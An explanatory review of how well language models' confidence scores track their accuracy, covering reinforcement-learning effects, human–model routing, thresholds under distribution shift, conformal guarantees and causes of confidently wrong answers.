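*Jev in Medicine* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with Jev on difficult diagnostic questions. Their expected calibration errors were too close to tell apart, at 0.084 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.105 for Jev, but GPT-6 Sol's confidence scores were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.768 compared with Jev's 0.645.

GPT-6 Sol also gave mostly high scores, with a probability of at least 0.9 for 93% of its answers on a broader set of medical questions. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, judged whether texts contained false or unsupported statements. It gave 65% of its judgments a confidence of at least 0.9, but 23% of those were wrong. If people reviewed only the 35% of judgments with confidence below 0.9, they would see 53% of the errors, about 1.5 times as many as in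 a random sample of the same size.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after they had searched for an answer. GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost every answer above 90, with an average of about 98, but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale and was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find.

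Newer models generally have lower ECE, though part of that improvement comes from higher accuracy. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 0.169 and got 58% of answers right, while Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069 and got 76% right. Yang, Zhang and colleagues warn in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) that such comparisons mix up calibration with accuracy. For example, a model that always states 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.05 if it is right 90% of the time and 0.35 if it is right 60% of the time.

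Comparing models of similar accuracy avoids most of this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on questions about events that took place after their training. Claude Opus 4.5 got 69% right with an ECE of 0.120, while GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, got 65% right with an ECE of 0.395. The gap in ECE mostly reflects how the models were trained to express confidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small study in which models guessed who wrote a text, supports the same conclusion. Among OpenAI's models, overconfidence fell from 60 points in GPT-4o to 1 point in GPT-5.6 Sol, while DeepSeek V4, also a recent model, had the lowest accuracy and some of the highest confidence.

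### What reinforcement learning does to the scores

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model tries a problem, software checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. A right answer earns the same reward whether the model was 60% or 99% sure of it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured the confidence of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, during this kind of training. The model's average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and by the end it was almost the same for every answer.

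A developer can add a penalty for misplaced confidence to the training reward. One method, RLCR, uses the reward *z* − (*s* − *z*)², where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *s* is the model's stated confidence. The reward is 0.99 for a right answer stated at 0.9, −0.81 for a wrong answer stated at 0.9, and −0.09 for a wrong answer stated at 0.3. Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of training on the same Qwen model, using eight sets of mathematics problems similar to its training data and eight sets of general questions.

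| Training | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, general | ECE, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.732 | 0.315 | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| RLCR | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| Practice with varied confidence values (CalibSFT) | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

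Rewarding only right answers barely changed the scores on mathematics and made them worse on general questions. The penalty helped on both, but much less on general questions. CalibSFT, a method introduced in the same paper, fine-tunes the model on examples with confidence values from the whole range. On general questions it nearly halved the ECE but lowered the AUROC, so the scores matched actual accuracy more closely on average but were worse at picking out errors.

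Wang and colleagues explain why the penalty alone leaves so much overconfidence. Reinforcement learning adjusts only what the model produces, so a model that almost never states a confidence of 0.3 has almost no chance to learn when 0.3 would be right. After RLCR, the model's accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower. Their training curves also show ECE falling with no gain in AUROC, which is hard to reconcile with the large gain on the mathematics tests.

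The same pattern appears in agents. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a small agent to state its chance of success as it worked through text-based games. Four versions of the calibration reward raised AUROC in the first steps by 0.05 to 0.10. ECE fell much further, mainly because the agent had learned that it usually fails. Its average confidence dropped from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, while its success rate was 0.057. Picking out whole tasks by confidence worked no better than before training.

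### A large test of routing

Shi and colleagues collected the broadest evidence so far on whether confidence scores help people and models work together. They assembled 3,957 items from eight datasets, with tasks such as spotting deceptive messages, judging whether a household robot should refuse a task, and checking facts. They kept only tasks on which a screening model got less than 70% right. They recruited 416 people online to give ratings and used the most common answer among three raters as the human answer.

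Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3% of the items and the unaided human committees on 62.5%. Only the committees were right on 12.7%, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Always choosing the right answer when either had it would have given an accuracy of 78.0%.

The researchers then tried to build a real chooser from four confidence scores, rescaled in different ways. One rule compared the model's confidence with the raters', another sent an item to people when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, and a third used both confidences to predict which side was right. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers picked the best rule for each of 260 combinations of dataset, score, rescaling and human–model pair after seeing the test results, but these rules still averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source.

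Although that average doesn't show it, combining Sonnet with unaided people produced a small gain over all 3,163 test items, raising accuracy from 67.0% to about 68%. Comparing the combination with the better single source is a stricter test, because people were more accurate than Sonnet on some datasets. On the robot tasks, people were right 84.7% of the time, Sonnet 78.3% and the combined system about 79%. Sonnet had often given the same wrong answer all five times, so the system did not use 39 human corrections on unsafe tasks.

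Jain and colleagues gained 1.6 points on their fact-checking task by routing the sentences where the AI was unsure to human raters. This helped because the raters stayed fairly accurate on those sentences. In the newer study, whether routing helped depended on the dataset. When Sonnet's five answers were split on questions about cultural knowledge, the people were right in 33 disagreements and Sonnet was right in 17. When its answers were split on reasoning puzzles, the people were right in 11 and Sonnet in 17. A low confidence score meant that the model might be wrong, but on the puzzles the people were even more likely to be wrong.

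Shi and colleagues also used five samples per item, while Jain and colleagues used up to 50. Shi and colleagues fitted each rule on items from several datasets and tested it on other items, including some from two datasets not used for fitting. Jain and colleagues tested their threshold on the same sentences they had used to choose it. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Shi and colleagues' test was larger and stricter, so it is still the better guide to what a company should expect when it applies one confidence rule to many kinds of work.

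### Asking a second model

A system can also ask a second model the same question and send the case to a person if the two disagree. This catches errors that the first model makes with full confidence, unless the second model makes them too. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet and Gemini often made the same errors. The two models' patterns of success and failure had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model and the human committees.

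Sonnet was wrong on 33.0% of the test items, and at least one of Sonnet and Gemini was right on 74.9%. Gemini was therefore right on only about 24% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are both wrong give the same answer, so a rule that flags disagreements would miss the other 76% of Sonnet's errors. With more possible answers, the rule would catch some of them, since the two models could give different wrong answers.

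### Predicting where the human will do better

*Learning to defer* estimates how likely the person is to be right as well as how likely the model is. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) introduced the approach in *Predict Responsibly*. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed a method that trains the model and the deferral rule together and approaches the best possible rule as the amount of data grows.

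Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model is right on case *x*, and *h*(*x*) the probability that the person is. If review is free, the rule is to defer when *h*(*x*) > *m*(*x*). If a review costs *k* and an error costs *L*, the rule is to defer when

(*h*(*x*) − *m*(*x*)) × *L* > *k*.

Chow's rule is the special case in which people are always right, so *h* = 1. With the earlier costs of $10 for an error and $1 for a review, a review is worth its cost only if the clerk is more than 10 percentage points more accurate than the model. For example, the model has a 60% chance of correctly reading a creased photocopy and the same chance with a badly faded receipt, so a confidence threshold treats them alike. A clerk has a 95% chance of reading the photocopy correctly, so the clerk should review it. The clerk's chance with the receipt is only 65%, so reviewing it would cost more than it saves.

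Deferring low-confidence answers can lower accuracy even when the second opinion comes from a larger model. In one test, Li's trial-reading model handed its least confident answers to Gemma 4 31B, which is about eight times larger. The combined accuracy was lower than the smaller model's alone at every deferral rate tried, and Li released the model without deferral.

To estimate *h*(*x*), a developer needs cases that have both a known right answer and an answer from the people who will do the reviewing. The sample must include cases on which the model is confident, so the review queue alone is not enough. Estimating a clerk's accuracy on one kind of document to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 documents if the true figure is 70%, and the company may have dozens of kinds. The estimate also goes out of date when the reviewers gain practice or the software shows them something new.

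Shi and colleagues trained a probe on 794 questions to predict, from the question alone, whether a person or Qwen3.5-9B should answer. It sent 95.8% of the more than 3,000 test questions to people and got 13 more right than sending all of them would have. On the reasoning puzzles, it got 44% right, compared with about 40% for people alone or the model alone. Human mistakes were harder to predict than the model's. An estimator trained to predict when a rater would be right reached an AUROC of only 0.606.

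### Ranking by the value of a review

If reviewers have time for only a few cases, those cases should be the ones where a review does the most good. A case can be very likely to be wrong and still be a poor use of time, because the reviewer has no way to find the right answer. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking answers by

review value = risk × repairability × harm / cost of review,

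where risk is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong, and repairability, between 0 and 1, is how easily a reviewer could correct it from the evidence at hand. They give a wrong number that can be checked against a table a repairability of 1 and a harm of 1. A claim that stretches a finding beyond what the source supports gets 0.09 and 2. If the risks are 0.6 and 0.9, the review values are 0.60 and 0.16, so the reviewer should check the number first, although the other answer is more likely to be wrong.

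The test of this idea used 720 answers about company accounts and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with time to review 144. Ranking by risk and ranking by review value both filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers. But about 43 of the errors in the risk queue could be fixed from the evidence, compared with about 102 in the review-value queue. Ranking by review value therefore routed nearly the same share of errors as ranking by risk, with a much higher possible catch rate.

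No people took part in this test. Park and colleagues chose the repairability values themselves and counted an error as fixed if a set rule could correct it. When they randomly changed those values by up to 0.3, ranking by review value still did better 84% of the time. In one run, however, none of the 60 answers that overstated a finding reached the queue, and the errors left unreviewed did more harm in total than under the risk ranking. A company that ranked its work this way would need another check for the serious mistakes its reviewers find hardest to correct.

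## What happens when new cases differ from the ones used for testing?

An operator chooses a threshold using labelled cases, which are past cases whose right answers are known, and then applies it to new ones. If the new cases differ from the labelled ones, the error rate among auto-accepted outputs may rise with no visible change in the scores or the review queue.

### Setting a threshold

Suppose the invoice company wants a selective risk of at most 2%. Its clerks find the correct amounts for a random sample of past invoices, and the software sorts those invoices by confidence score. The simplest way to set the threshold is to lower it until 2% of the accepted invoices in the sample are wrong.

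This method is unreliable because the threshold depends on which cases happen to be in the sample. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested it on GPT-4's judgments of which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. They used 500 labelled cases to set a threshold for 85% agreement with people, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits of the data. Agreement on the remaining cases reached 85% in only 54% of the runs.

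Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, add a safety margin. Their method, selection with guaranteed risk, counts the labelled cases *m* that a threshold would accept and the errors *k* among them. It then finds the error rate *b* at which so few errors would be unlikely, by solving

Σ<sub>j=0…k</sub> C(*m*, *j*) *b*<sup>j</sup> (1 − *b*)<sup>m−j</sup> = δ,

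where C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases from *m*, and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. If 10 of 1,000 accepted invoices are wrong, the observed rate is 1%, and with δ = 0.05 the upper bound *b* is 1.7%. The method searches for the lowest threshold with a bound under the target. It tries about 13 thresholds for 5,000 cases and divides δ among them, so that the overall chance of a wrong bound stays below δ.

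Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on a classifier for small photographs. They used about 5,000 photographs to set the threshold and another 5,000 to check it. With a target error rate of 2% and δ = 0.001, the system accepted 84.7% of the second group and got 1.5% of those wrong. The error rate stayed below the bound at all six targets they tried. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies the same idea to language models.

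The calculation assumes that the labelled cases and the new ones are independent draws from the same source. Some related methods need only the weaker condition that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Splitting one dataset at random guarantees this, but the company has no such guarantee because all its labelled invoices are older than the ones it wants to pay.

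### How cases change

A new supplier's layout changes the inputs but not the right answer to any given input, which statisticians call *covariate shift*.

The mix of familiar kinds of cases may also change. If a supplier's scanner breaks, creased photocopies might go from 5% of the invoices to 30%. The model's overall error rate could then change even if it stayed as accurate as before on photocopies and on all other invoices.

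Finally, the right answers may change. Suppose the company decides in January to record amounts before tax. An invoice that looks the same as last year's gets the same reading and the same score, but the reading is now wrong. No score computed from the invoice alone can detect this change.

In practice, new cases often differ from the test cases in several ways at once. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) studied chest X-ray collections that differ in scanners, patients and the share of patients with disease.

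### A rise in errors that the queue doesn't show

Suppose the company's 8,000 auto-accepted invoices include two kinds. The model misreads 1% of the familiar ones and 20% of the others, which are misleading because they print an old balance next to the amount due. Both kinds get a score of 0.97. Then a large supplier adopts the misleading layout.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading share of auto-accepted invoices | 2% | 20% |
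| Errors on familiar invoices | 78 | 64 |
| Errors on misleading invoices | 32 | 320 |
| Selective risk | 1.38% | 4.8% |
| Invoices in the review queue | 2,000 | 2,000 |

If *s* is the misleading share, selective risk is 0.01 + 0.19*s*, so the company misses its 2% target once *s* passes about 5%. The average score and queue length stay the same, and the clerks find as many errors as before. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 would not remove any of the new errors. Raising it above 0.97 would send the clerks all 8,000 invoices.

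### Evidence from images and medicine

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran an early large comparison of how confidence methods perform when new data differ from the training data. They trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on copies with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. They also tested a text classifier on newsgroup topics missing from its training data, and an advertising model, built from a dataset of 37 million examples, on inputs with some values randomly replaced.

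As the shift grew, accuracy and the quality of the confidence scores fell for every method. Temperature scaling fitted on undistorted photographs worked well on similar photographs, but calibration error rose considerably as the distortion increased. On the advertising data, temperature scaling gave worse Brier scores than the model's unadjusted probabilities. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks, known as an *ensemble*, performed best overall under shift, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

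Later studies tested deferral itself. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* found that the gap between real and ideal deferral widened as photographs became more distorted, and when a cancer detector received tissue images from a hospital outside its training data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret images of the Earth's surface, adding disturbances such as cloud and motion blur. The gain in accuracy from deferring the least confident 10% of predictions fell to zero as the disturbances grew stronger. For the most overconfident models the gain became negative, so deferring a random 10% would have been better.

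A change in how common each label is can cause similar failures. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) tested a method that returns a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set includes the right one. The guarantee held on familiar tissue images but failed on images from a different source. It also failed on familiar images after the researchers changed the mix of labels, because it applied only to the average across labels, not to each label.

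*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, 2026) found large differences between conditions in intensive-care data. Models were often uncertain about right predictions and confident about wrong ones, especially for rarer conditions, and deferral could make performance substantially worse. The study did not test a shift in the mix of cases, but its results suggest that confident errors would become more common if a rare condition did.

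### Evidence from language models

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested small open language models that choose from a list of options. They fine-tuned the models on four familiar tasks, such as sorting news stories and judging film reviews. They then used labelled cases from these and two other tasks to set thresholds for a selective risk of 10%. They tested three versions of each model on nine changed sets of cases, for 27 tests per model.

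| Method | Qwen3-0.6B: tests above 10% | Qwen3-0.6B: coverage | Qwen3-4B: tests above 10% | Qwen3-4B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top option, with a safety margin | 15 of 27 | 43% | 5 of 27 | 56% |
| Learned score, with a safety margin | 5 of 27 | 38% | 3 of 27 | 56% |
| Accepting only when a conformal set has one option | 14 of 27 | 54% | 9 of 27 | 74% |

The learned score also used the gap between the top two options and the number of options. This probably helped because a probability of 0.6 means something different with four options than with 77. The method in the last row limits how often the set leaves out the right option rather than selective risk, so its failures are less surprising.

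For some changes, no threshold was useful. One set contained requests to a bank, which the model had to sort into 77 categories, and another contained financial tweets. On these sets, 30% to 60% of the smaller model's answers were wrong even among the 5% in which it was most confident. In a separate test, the researchers removed the correct option from the list, so every answer was wrong. The larger model deferred only 17% of these cases when using the learned score.

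Milder changes did much less harm. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and applied them to answers from others. Agreement with people still met the target in more than 90% of runs, with slightly lower coverage. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) moved thresholds from one benchmark of long factual answers to another, and error rates still roughly matched the targets.

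But scores may not carry over even when the subject is similar. *BaseCal* (2026) found that temperature scaling fitted on one set of factual questions failed on another where the model's accuracy differed. The choice of score also matters. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the paper's own method had a calibration error of 0.08 when the language of the questions changed, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities.

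Probes show a similar pattern. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), they worked reasonably well on new questions from the same field, especially mathematics, but not consistently in other fields. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that probes beat other methods on one unfamiliar benchmark but did worse than stated confidence on another for several models. A company can therefore expect a threshold to work better after small changes in the cases than after large ones, but it can't tell whether new cases are similar enough without labelling some of them.

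### What the guarantees cover

Selection with guaranteed risk limits selective risk with probability at least 1 − δ. *Conformal risk control*, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) in a paper of that name, limits an average instead. Applied to review, it can limit the share of all outputs that are silent failures, meaning wrong and auto-accepted. If *k* of *n* labelled cases are silent failures at some threshold, the method picks the lowest threshold for which

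(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the limit. With 1,000 labelled invoices and a limit of 1%, it allows nine silent failures. The added 1 covers the possibility that the next invoice is one too.

The proof assumes that the next invoice is exchangeable with the 1,000 labelled ones, so it is equally likely to be any of the 1,001. Its chance of being a silent failure is therefore at most the share of silent failures among all 1,001, which the rule keeps to 1% or less. An invoice in a new layout is not equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

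Even without a shift, the 1% error rate is an average over all the labelled samples the company might have drawn. As *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out, the threshold set from one sample can have a higher error rate.

The original method also requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. Silent failures meet this requirement, but selective risk does not. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a version that works for selective risk. Its guarantee is weaker when removing one labelled case would move the threshold a long way. The new version still requires exchangeable cases.

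Jung and colleagues extend the high-probability guarantee to a chain of language models. A cheap model judges each case first, and if its confidence is below its threshold, the system passes the case to a stronger model. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no judgement. With a target of 85% agreement and δ = 0.1, the chain met the target in 91% of runs and judged 63% of the cases. The guarantee concerns agreement with most human raters, so it does not cover the raters' own mistakes.

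| Method | What it limits | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Selection with guaranteed risk | Errors among accepted outputs | Holds for at least 1 − δ of labelled samples |
| Conformal risk control | Silent failures among all outputs | Holds on average over labelled samples |
| Escalation through several models | Disagreement with human raters among accepted judgements | Holds for at least 1 − δ of labelled samples |

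*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* also gives a limit that holds under any shift. The rate of silent failures can exceed its target by at most the *total variation distance* between old and new cases, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. In the invoice example, the misleading layout goes from 1.6% to 16% of all invoices, a distance of 14.4 percentage points. With a target of 1.1%, the limit would be 15.5%. The actual rate would be 3.8%, so the limit is correct but too loose to help the company decide anything.

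### Reweighting old cases

If the company knows how the mix of invoices has changed, it can reweight its labelled invoices to match. The misleading kind has gone from 2% to 20% of accepted invoices, so each labelled example of it counts 10 times, and each familiar one counts about 0.82 times (0.80/0.98). The weighted error rate is 4.8%, which is correct for the new mix. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that conformal risk control still works under covariate shift if these weights are known, and they suggest estimating unknown weights from unlabelled new cases.

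The estimate may depend on very few cases. A sample of 1,000 accepted invoices would include about 20 misleading ones, and the model might get four of those wrong. If the sample happened to contain two or six such errors instead, the estimate would be 2.8% or 6.8%. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that large weights may require more labelled cases, while capping them generally introduces bias. It leaves open how to get a full guarantee when the operator has to estimate the weights.

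When cases change gradually, an operator can give recent ones more weight. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) introduced a weighted method that met its risk limits in simulations with gradual drift and sudden changes. But reweighting old invoices can't show how the model handles a layout that none of them had. If the company changes which amount it wants from each invoice, the old labels are also wrong.

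### Detecting a shift

Software can compare new cases with old ones and raise an alarm when they differ. Saeed and colleagues tested this on simulated streams of 200 familiar cases followed by 200 drawn partly or entirely from a changed set. One detector, which compared the model's last 50 answers with its usual mix, caught 95% to 99% of the changes in label proportions that detectors based on confidence or on the text missed.

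However, those changes had not made the models less accurate. A measure of how unusual each input looked was nearly useless for predicting errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger one. Using that measure to choose between thresholds made little difference. So a detector can flag a harmless change or miss one that causes many errors.

Applying the stricter of two thresholds to every case was more effective. The researchers set one threshold on the familiar tasks and the other on two different tasks. With a version of the learned score that used extra signals, the larger model missed the 10% target in two tests instead of six, while coverage fell from 60% to 53%. The researchers found this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a fresh test.

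Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. A company that runs an independent test every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one in 20 weeks. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses tests that stay valid however often the operator looks. It applies them to systems in which one language model grades another's work, and the grader regularly grades a fixed set of examples that people have already labelled. If its agreement with those labels changes, the grader must have changed. For the invoice company, a fixed set like this could reveal that a vendor had updated the model, but not that suppliers had changed their invoices.

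### Using recent labels

The most direct fix is to label some new cases and set the threshold again. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* recommends collecting a new labelled set for each setting where a model will work. The company could get these labels from random audits.

How much this helps depends on how the shift has affected the score. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) notes that calibration can get worse under shift even when discrimination remains useful. A new threshold can then restore the target. If the score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, as with the two invoice layouts, the company can use new labels to measure the higher error rate, but no threshold will remove it without sending almost everything to people. The company would need a score that takes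 the layout into account, or a rule that sends invoices with the misleading layout to a clerk.

Verifying a strict target also takes many labels. To show with 90% confidence that the error rate on a new supplier's invoices is below 1%, the company needs about 230 correct readings in a row. If the supplier sends 30 invoices a month, that takes almost eight months, and a single error would extend that. Until then, the company must either review all of that supplier's invoices or accept some without knowing that they meet the target.

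## Why are models confidently wrong, and can those errors be found?

Models make errors with high confidence scores both on unfamiliar cases and on the kinds of cases developers used for testing. The causes vary, and a search that finds errors from one cause may miss errors from another.

### Gaps and mistakes in the training data

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large body of text, leads to errors even if the text contains none. Birthdays are one example. Nothing else about a person predicts the date, so a model can learn it only from text that states it. Albert Einstein's birthday appears many times, and large models seldom get it wrong, but another person's may appear only once, in an obituary. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for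 Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves a lower limit on how often a pretrained model writes false statements. If the model is calibrated and false statements far outnumber correct ones, its error rate when writing statements is at least about twice its error rate when telling correct statements from false ones. For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

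A calibrated model with no information about a person's birthday would spread its probability over 365 dates, and the low score would send its answer to a human reviewer. Review can miss the error when a model instead puts most of its probability on one wrong answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes examples from eight subjects in which a model gave a false answer a probability of at least 0.97. For obscure facts, such as the year the University of San Diego was founded, the right answer never ranked among the top 50 candidates at any layer of the network. For better-known facts, the last layers pushed the right answer down. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies in which models made up more about concepts that were rarer in their training data, and it names medicine and law as fields with many rare terms.

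A mistake in the training data can be harder to catch than a gap, because the model learns a definite wrong answer. Suppose the clerks who labelled the company's training invoices always entered the old balance for one supplier. The model would learn to do the same and give those readings high scores. A test against the clerks' labels would count the readings as right.

Some errors come from the model's design. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out first and counted one D.

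### Misleading cues and the groups they affect

A model can also learn a shortcut that usually works. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) gives the example of a model that looks for fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so the model may learn to look for the tube instead. It can then miss the fluid in patients without a tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed and untreated.

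Language models use shortcuts too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that a model's repeated answers to multiple-choice questions agreed partly because of the position of the options. Shuffling the options is an easy way to expose this.

Shortcuts fail most often in groups that are rare in the training data. Jones and colleagues divided five datasets into groups by the correct label and a misleading cue. One group, for example, was blond men in a set of photographs where hair colour is correlated with gender. As they raised the confidence threshold for accepting outputs, average accuracy among accepted outputs rose on all five datasets, but often not in the group with the lowest accuracy.

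| Task | Misleading cue | Accuracy of the worst group as coverage fell |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Rose at some thresholds and fell at others |
| Fluid around the lung | Chest tube or other device | Rose at some thresholds and fell at others |
| Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Rose at some thresholds and fell at others |
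| Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rose from 65% to 75% at half coverage, while the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95% |

Deferring uncertain outputs can make the accepted ones more accurate in one group and less accurate in another, depending on how confidence is distributed within each group. An output's *margin* is its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. On the scale that Jones and colleagues use, confidence is 0 when the model is undecided and has no upper limit. A threshold of 1 therefore defers all outputs with margins between −1 and 1 and accepts the rest. If the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then in a group with a mean margin of 1, the model is right on 84% of all outputs and 96% of accepted ones. In a group with a mean of −0.5, it is right on 31% of all outputs but only 18% of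 accepted ones, because most of the outputs left after deferral are confident errors.

Review still reduces the second group's silent failures, meaning wrong outputs that nobody checks, from 69% of its cases to 31%. But anyone who trusts this group's accepted outputs because they passed the threshold would be badly misled.

Jones and colleagues reduced the problem with a training method that prioritizes the group with the highest error. When they then raised the threshold, accuracy improved in every group. The method needs group labels during training, so a developer must know which groups to protect.

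Two later studies point to different kinds of unequal treatment. Lechuga López's intensive-care results suggest that patients with a rare condition may get more errors that nobody checks, while the language tests by Yao and colleagues suggest that Javanese speakers would wait for a person more often than English speakers. A company that looks only at its overall selective risk would see neither problem.

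### Training that rewards a firm answer

Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests developers use to compare models usually reward guessing. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine graded this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for "I don't know".

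For example, two models take a test of 100 questions with four options each. Both can answer 60 correctly and can only guess at the other 40. One answers "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets about 10 more right and scores about 70, but it also gives about 30 wrong answers that can't be seen from the score.

Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence level stated in the question's instructions. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

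*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

"I don't know" still scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only if this expression is positive. Multiplying it by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. The model should therefore answer only when *p* > *t*.

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 at *t* = 0.75 (the paper prints 2) and 9 at *t* = 0.9. With a 3-point penalty, the guessing model's score in the example drops from 70 to −20, while the cautious model still scores 60. The rule is Chow's rule in different units. A wrong answer scores 1/(1 − *t*) points less than a right one, and "I don't know" scores 1 point less, so answering breaks even when the probability of being wrong is 1 − *t* and the probability of being right is *t*.

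They want this grading in the main tests that developers compete on, because a few honesty tests would not outweigh all the others. They also want the instructions to state *t*. Otherwise a model has to guess how cautious to be, and no single model would do best at every level of caution.

This argument explains why models guess, but not fully why their guesses get high confidence scores. A model that reads invoices has to give an answer every time, and a guess does little harm if its score is low enough for the invoice to be sent to a clerk. Separate evidence suggests that later training also raises the scores. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The rise in Qwen3-8B's confidence during training on mathematics, described earlier, fits this pattern.

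Better grading may not be enough to eliminate confident errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) conjectures that models may be fundamentally unable to separate all their true answers from their false ones. If so, a model that avoided every error would also have to withhold many right answers.

### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

Models sometimes make confident errors even when they have the relevant knowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked for questions that a model could answer correctly but got wrong with high certainty after the surrounding text changed.

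To test whether the model knew an answer, they had it answer each trivia question six times, once by always taking the most probable token and five times by random sampling. They counted the model as knowing the answer only if all six responses exactly matched the reference answer. They then put new text before the question. One version was a childlike request for help with a school project. Another, written with deliberate typing errors, described two students who only needed to pass a test.

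The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and *semantic entropy*. To compute semantic entropy, they sampled several answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how widely the answers were spread over the groups. Low entropy means high certainty. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers fell on the certain side of the threshold.

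A follow-up, *HACK* by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), used more ordinary prompts, including plain instructions to be accurate. For example, Llama-3.1-8B gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the original test, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. With the most realistic prompts, the models gave wrong answers to about 4% to 11% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Between 9% and 43% of such errors were high-certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. Multiplying the ends of the two ranges suggests that high-certainty errors affected roughly 0.3% to 5% of those questions.

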